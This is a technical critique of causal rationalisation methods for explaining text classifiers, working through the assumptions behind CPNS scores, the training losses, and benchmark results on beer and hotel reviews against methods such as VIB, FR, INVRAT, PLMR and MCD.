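$$\max\big[0,\;P(Y{=}1\mid A{=}1)-P(Y{=}1\mid A{=}0)\big]\le \mathrm{PNS}\le\min\big[P(Y{=}1\mid A{=}1),\;P(Y{=}0\mid A{=}0)\big]$$

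For rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the limits are 0.6 and 0.7, so the two populations in the table are the extreme cases. Narrowing these limits requires further assumptions. Tian and Pearl found the limits with a computer program that lists every corner of the solution space. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025), which extends the limits to causes and outcomes with more than two values, credits Li and Pearl with a later formal proof.

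The interval is narrow here because the feature has a strong effect. If half the texts would be positive with the feature and half would be positive without it, PNS can be anything from 0 to 0.5. For example, the word "not" could decide the label of every review and still have an average effect of zero, if it turned praise into complaint as often as complaint into praise.

### The three assumptions and the theorem

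For rationales, the assumptions concern a person who marks part of a text and then labels it on the basis of the marked words.

- Consistency means that if the person used the selection $z$, the recorded label is the one that setting the mask to $z$ would produce.
- Ignorability means that, for a given text, the choice of mask is unrelated to how the label would respond to different masks. It would fail if people who dislike caramel marked that word more often and also gave lower ratings whatever they marked.
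- Monotonicity means that changing the choice for one token never turns a wrong label into the right one. It would fail for "faint but lovely aroma" if the right label is "good", the full phrase leads to "bad", and dropping "faint" leads to "good".

Zhang and colleagues write that ignorability usually depends on experts including as many relevant variables as possible. For rationales, they take ignorability to mean that the text already contains all the information.

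With all three assumptions, the score of token $j$ is a difference between two label probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CPNS}_j=P(Y{=}y\mid Z_j{=}z_j,Z_{-j}{=}z_{-j},X{=}x)-P(Y{=}y\mid Z_j{\neq}z_j,Z_{-j}{=}z_{-j},X{=}x)$$

Without monotonicity, the score has no unique value, but it is at least as large as this difference, or zero if the difference is negative.

To prove the equation, we split the cases in which the selection leads to the right label into those where the label would still be right after flipping the choice for token $j$ and those where it would be wrong. The second group has probability CPNS. By monotonicity, the first group contains every case with the right label after the flip. The probability of a right label before the flip is therefore the probability of a right label after it, plus CPNS. Subtracting gives CPNS in terms of potential outcomes. Ignorability and consistency then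 let us replace the potential outcomes with the labels recorded under each mask.

The lower bound holds because two events with probabilities $a$ and $b$ must occur together with probability at least $a+b-1$. For example, if the label is right with the selection in 90 per cent of cases and wrong after the flip in 70 per cent, both must be true in at least 60 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues concede that monotonicity does not always hold, especially during training, so their method uses the lower bound. They prefer it to an upper bound because a high lower bound guarantees a high score. But ranking tokens by their lower bounds can put them in the wrong order. For example, a token with label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 has a lower bound of 0.6, which may also be its true score. A token with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.25 has a lower bound of 0.55, but its true score could be as high as 0.75.

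Monotonicity is also a stronger assumption than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues paraphrase it as saying that the true selection can increase the likelihood of the true label. Watson and Beckers study a similar condition, stochastic monotonicity, under which the feature never lowers the probability of the outcome, whatever the hidden circumstances. Even then, the difference between the outcome's rates with and without the feature is only a lower bound on the PNS. If half the texts have the feature, nothing confounds it, and the rates are 0.9 and 0.3, their formula gives a PNS between 0.6 and 0.675. Without the condition, the interval is only slightly wider, from 0.6 to 0.7.

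The strict version rules out every reverse response. If labels remain partly random even when every relevant factor is known, this version requires the outcome in each set of circumstances to be either certain with the feature or impossible without it. People who label reviews are unlikely to be that consistent.

Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. Tian and Pearl show that, under monotonicity, the overall share of positive cases must lie between the experimental rates with and without the feature. But passing this test doesn't establish monotonicity. The population with ten reverse responders passes if half its texts have the feature, because the overall share is then 0.6.

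### Detecting a noisy copy of a real cause

Zhang and colleagues' simulation, in which their score ruled out a noisy copy, shows what the difference can detect. They drew $X_1$ and $X_2$ from a normal distribution with a positive correlation and set $X_3$ equal to $X_1$ plus random noise. The label was 1 whenever $1+0.5X_1+X_2$ was at least zero. They used a training set and two test sets, each with 2,000 cases. One test set was of the same kind as the training set, and the other had a different correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$. They repeated the simulation ten times.

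*Causal rationalisation* scored a combination of features by fitting a logistic regression, a simple classifier, and refitting it with fewer features. When the correlation changed, the pair $X_1$ and $X_2$ still had the highest average lower bound and also gave the most accurate predictions.

When a classifier has $X_1$ and $X_2$, removing $X_3$ hardly changes the label probability, so the score of $X_3$ is close to zero. But removing $X_2$ from the pair loses information that $X_1$ cannot fully replace.

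If a selector has chosen only $X_3$, the score cannot hold $X_1$ fixed, so it compares the label's probability given $X_3$ with its probability given no features. Since $X_3$ resembles $X_1$, it predicts the label, and the difference is positive.

This is easy to calculate in a simulation by Wang and Jordan. A feature $Z_1$ is present in 40 per cent of cases, and the label matches it 80 per cent of the time. A second feature, $Z_2$, is a copy of $Z_1$ with some errors.

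| Difference in label probability | Copy wrong in 10% of cases | Copy wrong in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cause alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Copy alone | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Copy, with the cause held fixed | 0 | 0 |

Wang and Jordan likewise found that, when they did not hold the cause fixed, the copy's score rises as the two features become more correlated. They consider this reasonable because the copy becomes a better surrogate for the cause. For a rationale, however, this means that praise for an ale's colour scores close to zero only if the selector also includes the sentence about its smell, and can otherwise score well.

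In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, comparing whole combinations still favours the real causes, because noise makes the copy a worse predictor. In the example from *Invariant Rationalization*, all three sentences agree with the smell rating 90 per cent of the time, so none is a better predictor than the others. When a sentence agrees with the rating, selecting it alone raises the probability of the right label from 0.5 to 0.9, so each scores 0.4. If the selector keeps the smell and overall sentences and both are favourable, the probability of a good rating is 0.988. Dropping either one lowers this to 0.9, so each scores 0.088. The two sentences are interchangeable in this example, so no score calculated from its probabilities can distinguish them.

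The example does break one of Zhang and colleagues' assumptions. They assume that the label doesn't influence the text, but in the example the rating influences the overall sentence. Wang and Jordan make the same assumption and limit their analysis to labels from annotators who view a finished image.

### Nobody observes the true selection

In the theorem, $Z$ is the true selection, the words on which the label was based. Zhang and colleagues assume that the data contain $Z$, but in practice a selector that is still being trained produces the mask used in its place.

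If we applied the theorem to the selector's mask instead, the true CPNS of every token would be zero, and so would the difference in the theorem, because the drinker's rating does not depend on the mask. Ignorability would hold automatically, because the selector computes the mask from the text and random noise.

The estimated scores are not zero, because the predictor never receives the full text. It estimates $P(Y\mid R)$, the label probability given the selected words, whereas the theorem uses $P(Y\mid Z,X)$, which also depends on the rest of the review. The two are equal if the label depends on the text only through the selected words, as it does for the true selection in Zhang and colleagues' equation $Y=h(Z\odot X,N_Y)$. If the selector instead keeps the sentence about colour and drops the one about smell, the dropped sentence still influences the rating. The predictor's probability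 then reflects how often praise for colour accompanies a good smell, which is the kind of correlation the method is meant to exclude.

Zhang and colleagues reply that they treat the labelling process itself as the causal model, so that the true selection causes the label, and that they expect their method to capture that selection. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, because it shows how to score the true selection if we have it but doesn't imply that the selection with the highest estimated score is the true one.

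They also allow for people who choose later words based on earlier ones, which the noise term $N_Z$ can represent. They add conditional independence between words to the cases where the combined score is valid. This concerns how to combine the scores of single tokens, but the source of the mask remains a problem.

An experiment could provide the missing masks by showing many readers the same review, with different words hidden at random, and asking each for a smell rating. Zhang and colleagues note that randomised trials satisfy ignorability automatically, and in this experiment the label would actually depend on the mask. But the experiment would measure how the words influence readers, which may differ from what determined the drinker's rating. An exact score would still require monotonicity, because no reader can rate the same review for the first time under two masks.

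### Causes of the label and causes of the prediction

In practice, both probabilities come from the trained predictor. The program uses it to compute the probability of the correct label from the selected words, then switches whether one token is selected and repeats the calculation. A large difference shows that the token influences the predictor, but the predictor may have learned to rely on something that doesn't affect the rating.

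Zhang and colleagues added commas and full stops to beer reviews, as Chang and colleagues did with film reviews, so that the mark matched the label 80 per cent of the time. If the two labels are equally common, a predictor that has learned this pattern gives a positive label a probability of 0.8 when it receives only the comma. Without the comma, the probability falls to 0.5. The comma therefore scores 0.3, even though it had no influence on the reviewers' ratings.

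The score can still help to exclude the comma. If a favourable smell sentence predicts a good rating with probability 0.9, it scores 0.4 alone. With both the sentence and the comma, the probability is 0.973, assuming that each gives independent evidence about the label. Dropping the comma then lowers the probability by 0.073, and dropping the sentence lowers it by 0.173. The pair's score is the geometric mean of these two drops, 0.11, so the smell sentence alone has the best score.

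However, the sentence scores higher than the comma because it is the better predictor. If the mark matched the label 95 per cent of the time, the comma alone would score 0.45, more than the sentence. In this example, the estimated score ranks the two in the same order as the MMI criterion. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the trained selector still chose 37.9 per cent of the planted marks in smell reviews, but only 3.0 per cent in palate reviews. Both figures are lower than for VIB, so the causal term may well help, but it does not reliably exclude a feature that is useful for prediction.

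Most of the difficulties in this section disappear if we want to explain the predictor instead of the rating. The predictor's output depends only on the words it receives, so we can run it with and without the comma and observe both outcomes. We don't need to assume anything about unobserved labels. If the predicted label changes, the comma was necessary for that prediction, given the rest of the selection.

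Even then, the difference in probabilities measures how much a word changes the predictor's confidence, which can change without changing the predicted label. If dropping a word lowers the probability of "good" from 0.95 to 0.55, the difference is 0.4, but the predicted label is still "good". The difference is useful for judging whether a rationale is faithful to the predictor. To conclude anything about the causes of the drinker's rating, we would also need to know that the words affect the prediction for the same reasons that they affect the drinker's rating.

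### Texts that never occur

A predictor can fit all the available data and still make arbitrary predictions when a word is removed. Wang and Jordan attribute this to rank degeneracy, meaning that some parts of the input follow from others. In a smooth image, for instance, a pixel's value may follow almost exactly from its neighbours' values. The data then contain no images in which that pixel differs from what its neighbours imply, so they cannot determine the label probability for such an image.

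For text, suppose that every review in a corpus either praises both the smell and the colour or praises neither. Let $s$ and $c$ be 1 if the review praises the smell and the colour, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Consider predictors of the form

$$P(\text{good smell})=0.1+0.8s+\alpha(c-s)$$

In the data, $c$ always equals $s$, so the last term is zero and every value of $\alpha$ gives the same predictions and loss. But the scores require the probability after removing one kind of praise. With $\alpha=0$, the smell praise scores 0.8 and the colour praise scores 0, while with $\alpha=0.8$ the scores are reversed.

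Real correlations are rarely perfect, but every flipped selection has this problem to some degree, because reviewers rarely write a text with exactly one word missing. The theorem requires positivity, which means that for a given text, both the original and the flipped mask must have some chance of occurring. Otherwise one of the theorem's two conditional probabilities is undefined. Zhang and colleagues do not list positivity among their assumptions.

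Wang and Jordan deal with the problem by restricting which features they consider. They assume that a hidden common cause, such as the design of an image, makes the pixels vary together. Their method estimates this cause from the image and holds it fixed when calculating the effect of a feature. This works under three conditions:

- The image must reveal the common cause almost exactly.
- The feature must still vary when the common cause is fixed.
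- The feature must depend on a small enough set of pixels that every combination of their values can occur.

They check the first condition in a small example with five highly correlated pixels by fitting a statistical model with one hidden factor. They accept its estimate because the remaining variance is below 0.01 for every image, a threshold they describe as subjective. The training loss encourages the other two conditions by penalising features that the common cause predicts too well and features that depend on many pixels.

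If a genuine and a spurious feature are perfectly correlated, the common cause determines both, and Wang and Jordan's method selects neither. In the beer example, it would reject both the praise for smell and the praise for colour, because the data cannot show which one matters. Wang and Jordan assume that inputs are independent only once the common cause is fixed. Zhang and colleagues leave out that condition when they say that Wang and Jordan mainly assume independent inputs, and they describe their own assumptions as more relaxed. Their method is easier to apply to text because it doesn't have to estimate a common cause, but it will assign scores to both kinds of praise even when the training data cannot determine those scores.

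## Training a selector with the causal penalty, and its results on reviews

To train a selector with these scores, Zhang and colleagues add a third term, based on the scores, to the loss of VIB, which already penalises wrong predictions and selections of the wrong length. The new term falls when the prediction depends on each kept token. Because they keep VIB's length penalty, comparing their model with VIB indicates what the causal term contributes.

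### One step of training

The selector and the predictor are two copies of BERT-base, a 12-layer version of BERT. Each training step uses a batch of 256 reviews.

1. The selector draws a mask for each review with Gumbel-Softmax, at a temperature of 0.5.
2. From the tokens that the mask keeps, the program picks some at random. Their number is 5 per cent of the review's length.
3. For each of these tokens, the program makes a copy of the mask that drops this token and keeps the others.
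4. The predictor computes the probability of the true label from the original selection and from each copy. A token's estimated score is the difference between the two, or zero if the difference is negative.
5. The program computes the loss and adjusts both networks.

With $L$ for the cross-entropy, $\delta$ for the length penalty and $\mathbf r^{(k)}$ for the tokens picked in step 2, the loss is

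$$L(y,\hat y)+\lambda\,\delta(z)-\frac{\mu}{|\mathbf r^{(k)}|}\sum_{j\in\mathbf r^{(k)}}\log\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CPNS}}_j+c\big)$$

The weight $\mu$ is 0.1 and the constant $c$ is 1.

For example, the selector might keep six tokens of a favourable 60-token review. The program then picks three of the six, which is five per cent of 60, say "lovely", "aroma" and "the". From all six tokens, the predictor gives the label "good" a probability of 0.90. Without "lovely" the probability is 0.50, without "aroma" it is 0.85, and without "the" it is still 0.90. The scores are therefore 0.40, 0.05 and 0.

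Adding 1 to each score and taking logarithms gives 0.336, 0.049 and 0, which average 0.128. Multiplied by 0.1, the causal term lowers the loss by 0.0128. The cross-entropy for this review is 0.105, about eight times as large. Replacing "the" with another word that scores 0.40 would lower the loss by a further 0.011, as much as raising the probability of the right label from 0.90 to 0.91.

The program tests only tokens that the selector keeps. If the selector misses a good phrase, the causal term provides no direct signal about it, so the selector has to find the phrase through the cross-entropy or random variation in the masks.

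The causal term also trains the predictor, which can lower the loss by becoming less confident whenever a word is missing. If the predictor learned to give "good" a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.50 when "lovely" is missing, the score of "lovely" would rise from 0.40 to 0.50, even though the selector had chosen the same words. A high score after training can therefore come from better word choices or from a predictor that reacts more strongly to missing words.

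### The constant inside the logarithm

Zhang and colleagues add $c$ because the logarithm of a zero score would otherwise be minus infinity. The value of $c$ affects the gradient because $c$ is inside the logarithm, although they write that it "has no influence on the optimization of the objective function", which would be true of a constant added to the loss. As a token's score $s$ rises, the loss falls at a rate of $\mu/\big(n(s+c)\big)$, where $n$ is the number of tested tokens. The table compares these rates for the three words in the example.

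| Token and score | Rate at c = 1 | Rate at c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| "lovely", 0.40 | 0.024 | 0.081 |
| "aroma", 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.556 |
| "the", 0 | 0.033 | 3.333 |

With $c=1$, improving the useless word counts 1.4 times as much as improving the best one. With $c=0.01$, it counts 41 times as much.

The rates for "the" apply if its score is about to rise above zero. If dropping a word makes the correct label more probable, the difference is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. A small change in the difference then doesn't affect the loss, whatever the value of $c$. The causal term therefore gives the same penalty to a word that counts against the label as to a word that has no effect.

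The constant $c$ can also change which selection has the lower loss. With $c=1$, the average logarithm is 0.128 for the three tokens above and 0.113 for three tokens that score 0.12 each, so the tokens above have the lower loss. With $c=0.01$, the averages are −2.77 and −2.04, so the tokens that score 0.12 have the lower loss. They also have the higher geometric mean, 0.12 against 0.

The geometric mean was supposed to penalise even one useless token heavily. But for small scores, the logarithm of $1+s$ is close to $s$, so with $c=1$ the term behaves almost like an ordinary average and does much less to encourage efficient selections.

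A very small constant would also have a drawback, because it would penalise repeated evidence more. If two phrases are each enough for the label, both score 0 when the selector keeps them together. Keeping both instead of one then adds 0.46 to the loss with $c=0.01$, but only 0.07 with $c=1$, so the larger constant may well work better in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested other values of the weight and of the number of flipped tokens, but not of $c$.

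### The cost of flipping tokens

Each flipped token requires another prediction. The beer reviews in these experiments average about 90 tokens, and flipping four or five of them means the predictor makes five or six predictions per review instead of one. Flipping all nine tokens of a 10 per cent selection would take ten.

Doubling the length of a text doubles the number of tokens to flip and at least doubles the computation each flip requires, so the total extra computation at least quadruples. Zhang and colleagues left out beer reviews of more than 120 tokens to save computation, and they name long texts as the method's main limitation. They suggest scoring clauses or sentences instead of tokens, which would need fewer flips and might give more readable explanations.

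The extra computation is needed only during training. To explain a new review, the trained selector ranks the tokens once and keeps the top 10 per cent as the rationale. Training may also work with fewer flips, since accuracy and F1 changed little when the researchers varied the number of flipped tokens from 1 to 15 per cent of the text. In a typical beer review, 1 per cent is a single token.

### Beer and hotel reviews

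The main test used between 9,592 and 15,932 training reviews for each aspect and 200 annotated test reviews. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds. They first left out the usual continuity penalty, which discourages fragmented selections, because they also intended the method for medical records, where the important entries may be far apart. They then repeated the beer experiments with the penalty. The table gives the average rationale F1 without and with it.

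| F1, without / with continuity penalty | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 20.0 / 25.2 | 27.6 / 32.0 | 22.8 / 29.7 |
| VIB | 26.8 / 32.9 | 30.1 / 37.7 | 23.6 / 35.2 |
| FR | 23.7 / 31.8 | 28.0 / 39.5 | 22.4 / 33.7 |
| A2R | 25.9 / 34.3 | 29.8 / 41.2 | 25.4 / 34.6 |
| INVRAT | 26.7 / 36.7 | 28.3 / 33.2 | 23.8 / 31.9 |
| Causal penalty | 28.0 / 39.0 | 39.0 / 49.1 | 26.5 / 38.1 |

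The annotators marked 19.2 per cent of the words for appearance, 15.9 for smell and 12.7 for palate. A perfect selection of 10 per cent of the words would therefore have an F1 of about 69, 77 and 88, and a random selection of the same size would score about 13, 12 and 11. All the models do better than chance, but none comes close to these maximums.

Without the continuity penalty, the causal method leads by 1.2 points for appearance, 8.9 for smell and 1.1 for palate. Based on the standard deviations between runs, the standard error is about 1.0 for the appearance and palate leads, so chance could easily explain them. The smell lead is clear, with a standard error of 1.9. With the continuity penalty, the leads are 2.3, 7.9 and 2.9 points, and those for appearance and palate are about twice their standard errors. These runs are better evidence for the method than the main results. However,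 every run used the same 200 test reviews, so the standard deviations do not include the variation between different sets of reviews.

The comparison with VIB is the most useful for judging the causal term. Without the continuity penalty, the term adds 1.2, 8.9 and 2.9 points. Adding the continuity penalty to VIB instead adds 6.1, 7.6 and 11.6 points. For appearance and palate, discouraging scattered words therefore helped much more than testing whether each word was necessary.

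Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy and F1 are not sensitive to the weight $\mu$ between 0.01 and 1, which makes the gain for smell harder to interpret. At a weight of 0.01, the causal term can lower the loss by at most 0.007, yet removing it should turn the model back into VIB, with an F1 about nine points lower. The term could still cause a gap this large, since even a weak term can guide the selector once the cross-entropy is near zero. But part of the gap might also come from another difference in how the two models were trained.

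These scores do not test efficiency directly. Every model had to select the same share of words, so none could gain by giving a shorter explanation. Annotators also mark whole phrases, including words such as "is" and "the" whose removal hardly changes a prediction. A selector that replaced such words with informative ones outside the marked phrases could lose F1.

On hotel reviews about location, the causal method had an F1 of 36.9, compared with 35.3 for VIB, 34.4 for A2R, 34.0 for RNP and 33.5 for FR. The 1.6-point lead over VIB is smaller than its standard error of about 2.1, because VIB's results varied widely between runs. FR was the most accurate classifier, at 97.3 per cent against 94.0 for the causal method. INVRAT is missing because these reviews lack the graded ratings the researchers needed to construct its environments.

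Zhang and colleagues conclude from this test that their method can be considered for long texts, despite the limitation they name elsewhere. They report an average hotel review length of 708.7. But Liu and colleagues, in their work on the attacker A2I, report an average of 151 tokens for a location dataset with the same number of training reviews, 14,472. The larger figure may therefore count characters. If so, the hotel reviews are less than twice as long as the beer reviews, and the test provides little evidence about long texts.

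### Planted punctuation and imputed environments

Zhang and colleagues planted their commas and full stops in the training and validation reviews but not in the test reviews. The table gives the share of planted marks that each model selected in the validation reviews and its F1 on the test reviews.

| Per cent | Smell, marks selected | Smell, F1 | Palate, marks selected | Palate, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
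| RNP | 97.4 | 18.4 | 55.7 | 18.6 |
| VIB | 97.6 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| A2R | 60.7 | 26.8 | 39.7 | 22.0 |
| FR | 41.2 | 27.0 | 11.6 | 21.7 |
| INVRAT | 40.3 | 27.9 | 7.2 | 22.5 |
| Causal penalty | 37.9 | 37.8 | 3.0 | 23.8 |

For smell, the causal method selected 37.9 per cent of the marks, against 97.6 for VIB. This is the strongest sign that the causal term helps against a spurious feature. But FR, which has no causal term, selected only 41.2 per cent, and INVRAT selected 40.3, so the causal term is not the only way to get such a drop. For palate, the causal method has a clearer advantage over INVRAT, selecting 3.0 per cent of the marks against 7.2, but it classified the test reviews less accurately, at 73.0 per cent against 76.5.

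Neither beer test was a fair comparison for INVRAT. Chang and colleagues built its environments from the reviewers' ratings of the other aspects, but the public dataset gives only one aspect's rating for each review. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model for each aspect to predict the missing ratings from the text, then used these predicted ratings to divide the reviews into environments. A model that predicts the smell rating may rely on praise for the colour, which would distort the correlations that the environments are meant to expose.

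In Chang and colleagues' film reviews, the planted mark matched the label more often in one environment than in the other, which allowed INVRAT to reject it. In the beer reviews, the mark matched the label 80 per cent of the time throughout, and the researchers did not design the environments to vary this rate. INVRAT's 40.3 per cent therefore shows how it performs without suitable environments. This situation is realistic, and it supports the argument that a method for a single dataset is easier to use. But the result does not show that the causal penalty removes spurious words better than INVRAT when suitable environments exist.

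### FR at a lower learning rate

The learning rate sets how much each training update changes a network's parameters. Zhang and colleagues originally gave FR a higher learning rate than their own method because FR's accuracy fell at the lower one. They later found that FR selected much better words with a lower rate or fewer passes through the training data, and added these results to their paper. The table gives accuracy and F1 for training without the continuity penalty.

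| Accuracy / F1 | Appearance | Smell | Palate | Smell, planted marks | Palate, planted marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal penalty | 93.1 / 28.0 | 86.6 / 39.0 | 75.7 / 26.5 | 85.0 / 37.8 | 73.0 / 23.8 |
| FR, original setting | 94.5 / 23.7 | 86.0 / 28.0 | 77.0 / 22.4 | 84.5 / 27.0 | 76.2 / 21.7 |
| FR, one fifth of the rate | 90.0 / 26.3 | 81.7 / 35.4 | 80.0 / 31.8 | 65.3 / 42.7 | 71.7 / 34.7 |
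| FR, one tenth of the rate | 92.2 / 25.7 | 78.1 / 34.5 | 72.5 / 27.2 | 73.2 / 40.2 | 71.8 / 29.3 |
| FR, half the passes | not reported | not reported | not reported | 78.0 / 39.0 | 76.3 / 32.6 |

On the ordinary palate reviews, FR at one fifth of the rate beats the causal method in both accuracy and F1. With planted marks, all three new settings have a higher F1 than the causal method for both aspects, but for smell their accuracy is much lower. A classifier with 65.3 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give about 50, is not much use even if its rationales look good. For palate, halving the number of passes raises F1 to 32.6 and leaves accuracy at 76.3 per cent, both higher than the causal method's.

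One defence of the original comparison is that in practice nobody has annotations when choosing a learning rate, so accuracy is the natural guide. FR's accuracy is highest at its original setting for appearance and for both smell tests. In both palate tests it is highest at a new setting, though only by a tenth of a point with planted marks. If FR's setting were chosen by accuracy, the causal method would be ahead in three of the five columns and behind in two.

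Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method outperforms state-of-the-art methods. After the retuning, the claim no longer holds for palate. For appearance, the causal method still has the highest F1, but its lead over VIB is within the noise. For smell on ordinary reviews, its lead over the best competitor shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.6, which is slightly less than twice its standard error. The causal method remains the only one in these tests that combines an F1 near 38 on the planted smell reviews with an accuracy of 85 per cent.

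The retuning also makes the other comparisons less certain. Changing only the learning rate raised FR's F1 for palate by 9.4 points, while the causal term improved on VIB by 2.9 points. The researchers report no similar retuning of VIB, RNP, A2R or INVRAT, so we do not know how much those models would gain from it.

Some of FR's new results are also puzzling. At one fifth of the rate, its F1 for smell was higher after training on reviews with planted marks (42.7) than on ordinary reviews (35.4), although a misleading mark should not improve the selections. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many planted marks the retuned models selected, so the higher F1 does not establish that FR had learned to ignore them.

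### Comparing methods by their causal scores

Zhang and colleagues also computed the average estimated CPNS of every method on the beer test reviews. Their method scored highest on all three aspects. They write that this explains its better performance and indicates that the score is effective at finding true rationales.

The result is weak evidence for either conclusion, because only the causal method's training loss rewards a high CPNS. A high value shows that the training worked as intended and that the effect carried over to new reviews, but not that the selected words determine the ratings. The score also depends on how the predictor was trained. If the researchers used each method's own predictor, as the procedure suggests, only the causal method's predictor had been trained to react to missing words.

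FR's results give some reason to doubt the CPNS score. FR had the lowest CPNS of all the methods, yet it selected fewer planted marks than RNP, VIB or A2R. The researchers suggest that FR selects tokens more conservatively, so it avoids spurious words but misses some necessary ones. However, they evaluated every method on its top 10 per cent of tokens, so FR could not have selected fewer tokens than the others. They acknowledge that CPNS is not the only indicator of a model's performance.

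Human annotations are a better test because none of the methods used them in training. On that test, the main evidence for the causal penalty comes from the results for smell and the runs with the continuity penalty.

### Comparisons in later papers

Two later papers compare new methods with the causal penalty, but both copy its published scores instead of retraining the model, so neither is an independent check of the penalty. They do help readers judge how strong the competing methods were.

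Liu and colleagues trained FR with BERT and obtained F1 scores of 26.4 for appearance, 34.8 for smell and 30.9 for palate, each within a point of FR's score at one fifth of its original learning rate. Some of these researchers developed FR, so they had reason to tune it well, but the agreement between the two groups suggests that the retuned results are the fairer baseline. Adding the A2I attacker raised FR's scores to 33.6, 40.5 and 33.3, all above the causal method's 28.0, 39.0 and 26.5, though the lead for smell is small and comes from a single seed. A2I is designed to stop the selector and predictor from developing a code, so such codes, rather than spurious correlations in the reviews, may explain some of the BERT models' poor selections.

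Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, raise a more basic problem with the comparison. They trained several older methods on the smell reviews using GRUs, which are small recurrent networks, after removing long reviews in the same way. The table compares the F1 scores of these GRU models with those of the BERT models that include the continuity penalty.

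| Smell, F1 | RNP | INVRAT | FR | Causal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one layer | 41.8 | 44.1 | 50.2 | not tested |
| GRU, three layers | 44.9 | 45.0 | 53.7 | not tested |
| BERT | 32.0 | 33.2 | 39.5 | 49.1 |

FR with a one-layer GRU selects slightly better words than the causal method with BERT. In this test, replacing BERT with the GRU improved FR by 10.7 points, while the causal method beat its best BERT competitor by only 7.9. The causal penalty may therefore be compensating for a problem that BERT causes, and we can't tell from this comparison whether it would also help a GRU.

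Yuan and colleagues attribute the damage to the way BERT combines information from the whole text. Each layer mixes information from the other tokens into each token's list of numbers, and by the last layer the lists are so similar that the selector has difficulty telling the tokens apart. They measured the variation between tokens in six pretrained models and found much less in the final layer than in the earlier ones.

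The proposed remedy, PLMR, uses the first seven layers of a single BERT model to select words and the last five to predict the label. Two of the selecting layers also discard irrelevant tokens, and during training the predictor receives the full text as well as the rationale. With the continuity penalty, PLMR had F1 scores of 56.8 for appearance, 64.0 for smell and 50.2 for palate. These are 12 to 18 points higher than the causal method's scores, although PLMR does not estimate a causal score.

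PLMR may sacrifice some faithfulness to achieve this. The split suggests that the predicting layers receive the selected tokens in the form that the first seven layers produced. If so, those tokens already carry information from words that the selector dropped, and the dropped words could influence the prediction. The causal method prevents this because its separate predictor receives only the selected words. F1 does not measure this difference, because it compares the selected words only with the annotators' choices.

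## Causal criteria that need only one dataset

The CPNS penalty requires an extra prediction for every word it tests, and it only supplements a loss that rewards accurate prediction. A research group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology has instead tried to replace the MMI criterion. Its methods need only the original dataset and some assumptions about how the labels came about. They don't require environments, rewritten texts or word-by-word tests.

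### Words that add nothing once the cause is known

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* begins with a diagram of how a smell rating arises. Suppose that half of all beers come from a reputable brand ($U$). The sentence about taste ($T$) and the sentence about smell ($S$) each match the brand's reputation 90 per cent of the time, and the smell rating ($Y$) matches the smell sentence 90 per cent of the time:

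$$T\leftarrow U\rightarrow S\rightarrow Y$$

The taste sentence then agrees with the smell sentence in 82 per cent of reviews and with the smell rating in 75.6 per cent, although it influences neither.

A path in such a diagram is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Two rules determine whether a path is blocked, given the variables we know:

- If the path contains $\rightarrow o\rightarrow$ or $\leftarrow o\rightarrow$, knowing $o$ blocks it.
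- If the path contains $\rightarrow o\leftarrow$, it is blocked unless we know $o$ or one of its effects. For example, price and quality may be unrelated, but if beers sell out only when they are cheap or good, a sold-out beer that is not cheap must be good.

A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. The two are then statistically independent given that set. Here the smell sentence d-separates the taste sentence from the rating. If the smell sentence is favourable, the probability of a good rating is 0.9 whether or not the taste sentence is favourable.

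The paper proves that, when the label has no effect on the text, a rationale contains all the label's direct causes in the text exactly when it d-separates the remaining words from the label. If the rationale omits a direct cause, that cause still has an arrow straight to the label, which nothing can block. If the rationale contains all the direct causes, any path from another word to the label must pass through one of them, which blocks the path.

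Minimum conditional dependence (MCD) turns this result into a criterion. Given the rationale $R$, the label should depend as little as possible on the other words. Complete independence means that $P(Y\mid R)=P(Y\mid X)$, so the method minimises the divergence between the two:

$$\min_R\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\Vert\,P(Y\mid R)\big)$$

A single predictor $f_P$ estimates both probabilities. It trains on the full text and on the rationale, while the selector trains only on the divergence and the usual penalties $\Omega$ for length and fragmentation:

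$$\text{predictor: }\min\; H_c(Y,f_P(X))+H_c(Y,f_P(R))$$

$$\text{selector: }\min\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_P(X)\,\Vert\,f_P(R)\big)+\Omega(Z)$$

MCD is less of a departure from MMI than it appears. Averaged over all texts, the divergence between the exact probabilities is

$$H(Y\mid R)-H(Y\mid X)=I(Y;X)-I(Y;R)$$

The full text's information about the label, $I(Y;X)$, does not depend on the selection, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising $I(Y;R)$, which is the MMI criterion. With exact probabilities, the two criteria would rank selections in the same order, so any advantage of MCD must come from how it is trained.

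The theorem also assumes that the rationale is the same part of every text, but a selector can choose different words in each review. If the selector keeps a hyphen only in negative reviews, the hyphen can give as much information about the label as the full text, and the divergence falls to zero. In practice, such a code is harder to learn because the same predictor must also label full reviews, where a hyphen doesn't indicate the label.

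A test on filtered palate reviews supports this explanation. As in the DAR experiment, the selector initially signalled the label through the first token. At thresholds of 65, 70 and 75 per cent, MCD's F1 was 62.6, 61.4 and 63.1, while FR's fell from 63.4 to 51.0.

### Scoring the text that remains

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, remove the rationale and examine the rest of the text, $X_{-R}$. Their criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), looks for the words whose removal changes the label probabilities most:

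$$\max_R\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\Vert\,P(Y\mid X_{-R})\big)$$

Suppose the review also contains a sentence about the size of the bottle, which is unrelated to anything else. Removing it changes nothing. Removing the taste sentence also changes nothing, because the remaining smell sentence contains all the information about the rating. A spurious sentence therefore scores the same as noise, and only the smell sentence gets a positive score.

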